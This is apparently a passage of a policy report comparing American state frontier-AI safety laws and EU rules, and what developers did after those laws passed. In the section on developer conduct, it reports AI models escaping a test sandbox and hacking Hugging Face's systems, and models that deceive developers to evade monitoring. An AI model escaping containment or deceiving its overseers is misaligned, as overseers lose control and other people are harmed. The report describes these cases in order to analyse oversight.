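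Capital rules are an even less certain guide. Banks regularly lose money on loans, so a supervisor can compare a bank's predictions with its actual losses, yet Bear Stearns looked safe by the official measure before it collapsed. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes to check a developer's risk estimates against. Lenders also charge a weak bank more because they could lose money if it fails. Most victims of a biological attack aided by an AI model would have no contract with the model's developer, and no way to charge it for carelessness beforehand.

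The SEC's experience applies most directly to the outside evaluators that some developers now invite in. An evaluator may find that a developer's safety team is understaffed or that a model has exceeded one of the company's own risk limits, much as SEC officials found similar problems at Bear Stearns. If the evaluator cannot delay a release, it needs a regulator that can and is willing to, even when the developer meets every formal requirement.

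## What the frontier AI laws of 2025 and 2026 require

The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted since 2024 mostly require developers to write safety plans, follow them and publish information about their models, which is less than the European Union requires. None of the three states lets an official stop a release because a model is dangerous, though California came close in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047.

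### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a developer would have needed safeguards before training began, including cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep the results. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk and required developers to hire outside auditors. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

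The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for repeat offences. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction.

Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He then commissioned the expert report on which legislators based a narrower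 bill.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed that bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

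A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer handles ten subjects, such as deciding when a model has become dangerous, securing unreleased models against theft and managing risks from its own internal use. The framework concerns only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

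The developer must review its framework every year and can change it at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer would risk a fine for breaking a promise to spend eight weeks testing for biological weapons risks, but under this rule it could cut the promise to three weeks without risking a fine.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, though they may report that none were. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

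All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most types of incident count only if they have already caused harm. The theft of a frontier model's files, for instance, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The exception is that developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

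The law forbids retaliation against employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, but only if their job involves handling the risk of critical incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. If a covered employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

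Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law without risking that penalty.

### How negotiators narrowed the bill

Legislators cut the maximum fine, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and, by September 2025, removed a requirement for independent audits. They had added the audit requirement that July, according to CSIS. They had delayed its start until 2030 to give AI auditors time to grow as an industry, which *SB 53*, an earlier analysis by the same Assembly committee, called a "nascent industry."

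The attorney general also lost the power to update which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can make them. Another amendment excused false or misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, which moved the bill further from addressing Newsom's concern about smaller models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to any test based on company size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build powerful models. They also complained that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and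 Consumer Protection called the resulting bill a "very light-touch approach".

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its entire text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise adopted much of the California law. From 1 January 2027, developers in New York will face the same computing and revenue thresholds as in California and the same kind of framework, but will have only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan point out in *The new frontier* that SB 53's special whistleblower protections remain one of the main differences between the two laws.

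Governor JB Pritzker signed a third law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty 2026). Its definitions and its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports closely follow California's. But it also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

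The Illinois audit would help expose broken promises. If a developer promised eight weeks of testing in its framework but stopped after three, the auditor should find the gap and report it. In California, the attorney general might never learn of it unless an employee came forward. But the Illinois auditor judges whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, not whether eight weeks was enough. Government inspectors in American meat plants had a similar limitation.

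The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Legislators had amended it to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential information, and had delayed its main duties by a year.

### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and places extra duties on providers of those that pose "systemic risk". By default these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, but regulators can add smaller ones. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Systemic risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as well as the catastrophes that the American laws cover.

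The accompanying Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. Like the state laws, it is built around a written safety framework. But the duty to mitigate risk comes from the act, so a provider could follow its own framework and still not do enough to meet that duty. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that no American state has given its officials.

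As adopted in 2024, the act applied these duties from 2 August 2025 and allowed the Commission to enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in sales, the maximum would be $300 million.

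| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on severity, under the code |
| Independent audit or evaluation | Optional | Optional | Annual audit | Not required by the act |
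| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California, New York and Illinois can all accept equivalent federal rules in place of some of their own. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California and New York allow this only for incident reporting, while Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits.

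### What kind of duty each one is

These laws and the vetoed bill combine fixed minimums, general duties, duties to follow a company's own plan, duties to disclose information, and demands that go beyond current practice. The effect of a duty to disclose depends mainly on the people who read the information.

| Duty | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Report an incident by a deadline | SB 53 | Fixed minimum |
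| Provide an anonymous reporting channel | SB 53 | Fixed minimum |
| Write and follow a safety framework | All three state laws | Own plan |
| Publish risk summaries with each new model | SB 53 | Disclosure |
| Register with the state | RAISE Act | Disclosure |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois SB 315 | Beyond current practice |
| Be able to shut a model down completely | SB 1047, vetoed | Beyond current practice |
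| Mitigate systemic risk | EU AI Act | General duty |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | SB 1047, vetoed | General duty |

The Illinois audit goes beyond current practice but requires no new technology, so it is much less demanding than the 1970 vehicle standards were. The main difficulty may be finding auditors. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

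### Why it matters that the laws copied existing practice

CSIS found that the state laws that passed match what the industry already did, although the California Legislature noted in SB 53 that not all developers reported enough. Latham & Watkins told developers that if they already had systems for complying with the California and New York laws, Illinois would require no significant new spending for more than a year.

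This makes the laws' effects hard to measure. Suppose four of five developers publish frameworks before a law and all five do afterwards. Comparing the two counts suggests that the law added one framework. But if competition would otherwise have led two of the original four to withdraw theirs, the law accounts for three. If the fifth developer was about to publish anyway and nobody would have withdrawn, the law accounts for none.

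Companies may also have adopted the existing practice partly in response to earlier threats. Anthropic published its first framework before SB 1047 existed, but Meta published its own only after California had debated and vetoed that bill. Meta might have wanted to discourage another bill, or it might have been keeping the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that leading developers signed in May 2024. If the threat of legislation did produce some of the frameworks, a later law requiring them deserves credit only for preserving any that would otherwise have lapsed.

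Readers could also mistake a change in a framework's wording for a decline in safety effort. A large developer can now be fined for breaking its framework, so its lawyers have a reason to replace precise promises with vague ones. A framework that promised eight weeks of testing might come to promise "appropriate" testing while the safety team carried on exactly as before.

The effect of a legal duty is easier to measure when the duty departs from earlier practice. The Illinois audit is the most promising case, because researchers could assess how closely developers follow their frameworks before 2028 and compare the results with auditors' later findings. The earlier assessment would require access to companies' internal records. Researchers would also lack a good comparison group, since the large developers sell the same models nationwide and will all face the audit at once.

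## What AI developers did after the laws passed

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, long enough for a first comparison of developers' behavior before and after. Developers have since published new legal documents and more detailed accounts of risk. There is much less evidence that the law changed their safeguards, since the best-documented safeguard is older than the law and no law required the most striking act of restraint.

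### Frameworks before the law applied

In December 2025, researchers published scores for the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. They judged how each company identified, analysed and reduced risks, and how it governed that work. Their 65 weighted criteria were adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

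The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 companies would have scored 54 percent, so even Anthropic could have improved a good deal by copying its peers. Many commitments were also too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them, which matters more once a state can fine a company for breaking them.

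Scoring the 2026 documents on the same criteria would show whether legal force made them more precise. The closest later evidence covers only promises to pause development. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that regularly assesses nine AI companies, found in its mid-2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

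### Two documents at one company

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53 (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025)). The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework Anthropic has had since 2023. Anthropic said the new framework would serve SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the RSP would remain a voluntary statement of best practice, even where that went beyond the law.

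OpenAI (2026) did much the same five months later, on 28 May, when it announced a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules. It kept its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, sees Anthropic's two documents as a way to limit the company's legal obligations. Writing for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the RSP because it defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them.

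The compliance framework covers at least as wide a range of subjects as the RSP. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, it covers cyberattacks, biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation, sabotage, and loss of control. The RSP's thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Gallagher's complaint is about the strength of the promises. When Anthropic published the compliance framework, the RSP still named safeguards that the company would add if a model became dangerous enough, and committed it to pausing if it could not add them. Anthropic has since loosened the RSP, so the two documents are probably closer in strength than before.

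The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", supports a similar criticism. It sorts models into three tiers for each of several risks. A model reaches the second tier for weapons, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. But the framework does not name any safeguard that OpenAI must apply when a model reaches a tier. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and says it "may" seek advice from outside experts. OpenAI could therefore skip eight weeks of outside testing for biological weapons risk without breaking this framework.

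OpenAI does make one firm promise in the framework, which is not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It must also write down why it considers a risk acceptable. Because OpenAI decides what is acceptable, the promise mainly rules out releasing a model that OpenAI itself has judged too risky. An employee who saw such a release could report a clear breach.

A company may also have ordinary reasons for keeping two documents. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework uses a different definition of catastrophic risk from the law's and does not depend on the law's computing thresholds. Its lawyers oversee changes to the legal document, which could make that document poorly suited to trying new methods. Still, companies limiting their exposure to fines would be expected to keep separate documents. The practice is consistent with a ceiling effect on legal promises, but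 it does not show that either company tested its models less.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its RSP with a version that no longer committed it to pause. In December, the company had praised the law for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment openly, and the commitment was in its voluntary policy rather than its SB 53 compliance framework. Even if it had been in the framework, the law would have let Anthropic remove it.

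The new RSP separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by state-backed attackers, which the old policy required at higher capability levels, is now a recommendation for the industry.

In place of the dropped commitments, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. These reports also cover models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. The roadmap's goals aren't binding, but the company says it will grade its progress in public. By April it had met two of them, one of which was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects (Anthropic (2026)).

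Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade governments or rivals to act. The political climate was "anti-regulatory". One company might be unable to put some of the higher-level safeguards in place alone.

Karnofsky, who led the revision, denies that he suddenly lost hope for regulation and revised the policy in response. He had thought for some time that sufficient regulation was unlikely, and he mainly wanted to correct flaws in the old policy's design. For example, protecting models against state-backed thieves within two years would have required a pause of perhaps several years or a similar sacrifice. He also felt pressure under the old policy not to declare dangerous capabilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

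These accounts are compatible if weak regulation was a long-standing condition and not the trigger. SB 53 is also an unlikely cause, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, starting months before the governor signed the law. The dates alone might suggest that Anthropic cut its commitments to match a legal minimum.

The prospect of regulation could still have mattered in another way, because a company gives up less by pausing if its rivals will soon have to pause too. Anthropic might have found its old promise to pause easier to keep if it had expected Congress to bind the whole industry, but Karnofsky says he never thought it wise to commit to slowing down alone.

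Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the revision and later warmed to it. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and the old policy had an escape clause for when competitors did not adopt similar safeguards. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They point out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections and promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards if the costs were comparable.

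Legal requirements may explain part of the new openness, according to their analysis. The contents of the risk reports broadly match what developers are expected to include in their regular confidential summaries to California and in their reports under the EU's code. If Anthropic had to prepare much of this material anyway, publishing it would have taken little extra work. However, the company chose to make it public, and the state laws did not require a single published judgement of overall risk.

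Anthropic has revised the policy three times since. In April it added a sentence clarifying that it could pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. No state law required this change either.

### A safeguard that came first

In May 2025 Anthropic activated filters that check users' prompts and its models' answers, and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so hard to trick without something like the RSP. The filters needed work from many departments with other priorities, and a published goal gave the staff responsible for the filters a reason to insist on that work.

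The filters are better evidence of effort than a framework, because they operate on real conversations and sometimes inconvenience paying customers. They also predate all three state laws. Bills were pending in California and New York at the time, so the threat of regulation may have played some part, but the people who did the work credit the company's own policy. Karnofsky is unsure whether this goal deserved so much attention.

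The example helps explain why the two-document practice matters. If detailed voluntary promises lead staff to build safeguards, making a vaguer document the legally binding one does no direct harm as long as the voluntary one stays in place. But the law then gives little protection to the promises that have done the most to produce safeguards.

### The first alleged breach

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework required special safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

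OpenAI denied this. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. Its tests and its internal safety advisers had found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

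The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Without a ruling, the case shows only how an alleged breach can depend on the meaning of a sentence the company wrote. OpenAI tried to clarify that meaning in the safety report it published with the model, after it had already decided to release the model. If OpenAI had read its own rule cautiously, it would have delayed the release or changed the rule first.

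OpenAI's May framework, which it now uses to comply with SB 53, may prevent a similar accusation. The framework does not list specific safeguards for a model with dangerous cyber abilities, so an accuser would have to argue that OpenAI's measures were not "appropriate", which is harder to prove than the absence of a promised safeguard. OpenAI may have had other reasons for writing the framework so generally, since it also had to meet European rules.

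Gallagher describes similar disputes involving two other companies. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49 percent. In February 2026, after the law took effect, Google released a much improved version of its Deep Think system and at first pointed to safety evaluations of an earlier model. When the Midas Project asked again, Google said it had run additional evaluations.

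These cases come from a group that looks for violations, and the companies dispute its interpretations. The cases cannot show whether violations became more or less common, but they suggest that the law had not yet led every developer to settle doubts about its own rules before a release.

### The incident SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Several got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days later.

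SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the episode to the state, according to KQED. Most of the law's reporting duties apply only after serious harm, and the duty covering deceptive models excludes tests designed to provoke deception. A lawyer could argue that this exclusion did not apply, because OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, not whether they would try to escape. But the state would still have had to show that the models used deception and that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk.

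OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July anyway, and also told law enforcement and other authorities. A day earlier, it had announced that it had paused another unreleased model after a separate escape. The 21 July disclosure is only limited evidence that developers will report incidents voluntarily, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, though OpenAI might have hidden its own part for longer.

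By the time KQED reported on the case, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their controls. Other developers may have had no such incidents, or may not have disclosed them. A count of public incidents would therefore make the more open companies look more dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law cannot provide that evidence well if it leaves out an event like this one. The European duty has similar uncertainties, and LawAI recommends interpreting it in light of its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

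The incident also shows how little outsiders can learn about a safeguard from a framework. OpenAI's framework, published less than two months earlier, described continuous monitoring and running models in isolated environments with "restricted egress by default", meaning that outside connections were limited. Neither statement promised that the controls would hold, and outsiders could not tell from them how well the controls worked.

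### Action by the attorney general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). At about the same time, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, in *Rob Bonta*).

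California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its AI agents had escaped. The title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

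OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. It said that since July it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system to recognise when AI agents act against its instructions. In August it had also asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

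OpenAI listed these improvements on the day Bonta sued, so the suit did not cause them. The investigation may have encouraged some, but the attack is at least as likely an explanation, because it embarrassed the company and exposed specific weaknesses for its engineers to fix.

Bonta's suit may matter more than SB 53 to a developer deciding how carefully to contain its next model, because a court order that changed how the company tests its models could cost it far more than the fine under SB 53. But the court has yet to rule, and the suit followed a break-in that had already harmed another company. If the models had stayed contained, the same weak controls might have attracted no attention.

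### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, when it learns from a very large body of data. The company had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. No state law required either step, and by then Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer contained a promise to pause.

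A six-week training delay is a real sacrifice for a company racing its rivals, but its effect on dangerous capabilities may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone them by a median of two to three days. The figure may be low partly because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. The estimate also doesn't account for the delay's purpose. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal, the public would benefit even if the model arrived almost on schedule.

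Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Expected legislation could plausibly have influenced him, because he announced the delay a few weeks after the Democrats won Congress, in an essay that also outlined a federal law. He is unlikely to have been trying simply to prevent legislation, since he was asking Congress to act. A company that wants rules for everyone can use a short delay to show that such rules are workable, much as DuPont's offer on refrigerants encouraged tighter limits. Concern about the next model would also explain the delay without any political motive.

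The episode weakens the claim that a company that drops a binding promise will never slow down. But it gives little reassurance about the rest of the industry, because Anthropic chose the timing, length and conditions of its own slowdown.

### Separating the laws from other causes

The table sets the main changes beside what state law required of them and the other explanations that fit best.

| Change | Kind | Required by state law? | Other likely causes |
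|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons filters, May 2025 | Safeguard | No | Its own published policy |
| Separate compliance frameworks, 2025–26 | Document | A framework, but not a second one | European rules |
| Anthropic's public risk reports, 2026 | Disclosure | Only in part | Replacing the promise to pause |
| OpenAI's account of the July incident | Disclosure | No, according to KQED | Hugging Face's announcement |
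| OpenAI's stronger controls after July | Safeguard | No | The incident and the state's investigation |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Safeguard | No | Concern about the next model; expected federal law |

State law most clearly affects documents. Incidents and companies' own policies explain the safeguards better than the law does. Competition also explains the weaker promises to pause better than the law does, since Anthropic said openly that it could not bear the burden of pausing alone. The influence of customers is harder to judge. A business that buys AI services might demand better security after the July attack, but it has less reason to ask how long a developer tested for biological weapons risk.

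The laws may still have kept companies from dropping safeguards. Outsiders might not notice this effect, because companies do not announce that they have kept a safeguard. Confidential summaries and internal reporting channels may also have changed decisions without outsiders knowing.

Researchers could use SB 53's revenue threshold to look for such effects, because growing companies will cross it in different years and take on the heavier duties the following January. They could record each company's testing time, safety staff and outside reviews for a year before it crosses the threshold and a year after. If the law affects safety effort, these measures should change when the duties begin, but not at companies already covered. Growth would complicate the comparison, because a larger company can afford more testing and attracts more scrutiny, but its effects should appear gradually rather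 than all at once in January.

As a second test, when a developer deletes a precise promise from its legal framework, researchers could check whether its staff still do the work. If they do, that would suggest the deletion only reduced the company's exposure to fines. If the testing stops within a few months, the deletion would look like a real cut in safety effort. Researchers could check this much more easily if they had access, even years later, to the confidential summaries that California receives.

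## Which lasts longer: statutes, executive actions or threats?

How much an AI law changes a developer's behaviour depends partly on how long the developer expects the law to last. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied why Congress amends some laws soon after passing them and leaves others alone for decades. In a later project, they pointed out that firms have little reason to invest in complying with a law they expect legislators to repeal or revise.

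Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million to build and saves a developer $8 million a year in expected penalties while a law is in force. If the law has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, the expected savings total $80 million, ignoring interest, and the developer builds the safeguard. If the chance is 50 percent, they total only $16 million, and the developer doesn't build it. The law's long-term survival matters less for the eight-week biological weapons test, because the developer repeats the test for each model and needs to know only whether the law will apply to that release.

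### How each instrument ends

| Instrument | What can end it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory threat | A lost vote, a veto or fading interest | Possibly nobody |
| Executive order | Another order, a statute or a court ruling | Usually the president alone |
| Agency rule | A new rule, a court ruling or a vote of Congress | The agency, a court, or Congress and the president |
| Statute | Repeal, amendment, expiry or a court ruling | Usually a legislature and the president or governor |
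| Enforcement of a statute | Budget cuts, lower penalties or a decision not to bring cases | Sometimes a single official |

Threats are the least durable of the three. A proposed cap on credit card rates was a serious prospect for about a week in 1991, and New York's proposed ban on dangerous models lasted six months after the state senate passed it.

An agency that wants to withdraw a rule normally has to propose the change, take public comments and give reasons that will satisfy a court. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recent rule more quickly, through a resolution that needs only a simple majority in the Senate and the president's signature. Hart-Curran (2026), in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, explains that courts cannot review actions taken under the act and that the agency cannot issue a similar rule later. Congress has 60 legislative days to start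 the process, and The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* notes that the count restarts if Congress adjourns before the 60 days are up. A new president and allies in Congress can therefore cancel rules from the last months of the previous administration.

Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel one rule before 2017, 16 in 2017 and three in 2021. It cancelled 22 more in 2025, for a total of 42, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025). Agencies had issued more than 109,000 rules since 1996, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*, so the average rule had almost no risk of repeal. But most rules are routine, and the risk is much higher for a rule that an industry dislikes and an agency finishes just before an election, such as the repealed bank overdraft rule.

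### How long orders and statutes survive

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined all the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013, which were about a quarter of the orders issued in that period. *Between Two Fires* also counts smaller changes, and finds that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, and changed some orders in more than one way.

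These figures include both political reversals and the routine removal of outdated orders. In 1986 Ronald Reagan cancelled more than 360 orders at once, most of them obsolete. A non-ceremonial order has about an 11 percent chance of being revoked in the term after it was issued, and the chance is about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president comes from the other party. Most orders therefore survive a change of party, but many of them concern undisputed matters, and new presidents target the ones they campaigned against. In his first year, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders.

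An order's effects can also outlast it. In 2015 Barack Obama recalled tracked armored vehicles and some other military equipment from local police forces, and the Defense Department scrapped much of it. When Donald Trump revoked the order two years later, the equipment did not come back. *Persistent Unilateral Action* argues that a president can make a policy last by strengthening groups that will defend it.

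Congress rarely repeals major statutes. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. By comparison, David Mayhew counted 267 major laws between 1946 and 1990, or about 12 per Congress. The two lists define "major" differently, so the implied ratio of one repeal for every nine new laws is only a rough guide.

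In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa describes a comparison of every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years. Repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, spending bills or renewals of existing programmes. One reason is that a repeal offers little to bargain over, because it returns policy to a known earlier state. Another is that people who benefit from a law will fight to keep it.

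A law is most likely to be repealed in its first ten years, and when a united party returns to power after a long time in opposition. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) gives the example of the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995. The study's statistical model implies that a one-standard-deviation rise in their unity raised the probability of repeal by 208 percent, to about three times its earlier level, though the probability may still have been low.

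Counts of repeals leave out laws that Congress weakens but keeps. In 2017 Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under Obama, but they reduced the penalty for being uninsured to $0. Before the 2025 session, Ragusa thought Joe Biden's subsidies for clean energy and semiconductors had a good chance of surviving, partly because many recipients were in Republican districts. The semiconductor subsidies survived, but in July 2025 Congress ended or shortened many of the clean energy tax credits while keeping much of the rest of the law that contained them.

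Maltzman and Shipan study amendments as well as repeals. They find that laws made by diverse coalitions are less durable than those made by strong, unified ones, and that Congress amends laws sooner if it passed them under divided government. A federal AI law passed in 2027 would be a product of divided government, because it would need support from both a Democratic House and a Republican president. Later amendments could strengthen or weaken such a law, so a developer could not assume that its original terms would last.

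### Why some reforms last

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows several American reforms after Congress passed them, including airline deregulation and emissions trading. He argues that reforms last when they break up the old arrangement of interests and give new groups a stake in the change, and that popular support at the time of passage is not enough. One of his cases is a 1988 law that expanded Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to cover catastrophic medical costs. Congress repealed it after 16 months, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government.

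Government purchasing reforms in the 1990s lasted only in part. According to Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008), they won the support of many career officials and new technology suppliers. But the old interest groups remained, and members of Congress still had more to gain from exposing scandals than from defending officials who took risks.

California's SB 53 creates few groups with a financial interest in keeping it, because published frameworks earn little money for anyone except the lawyers who help write them. The Illinois audit requirement should create a stronger constituency from 2028, because auditing firms will hire staff and sell a service that depends on the law. These firms may defend the requirement even if their audits are of little use, so the law's survival would not show that it works.

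### Dodd-Frank and Silicon Valley Bank

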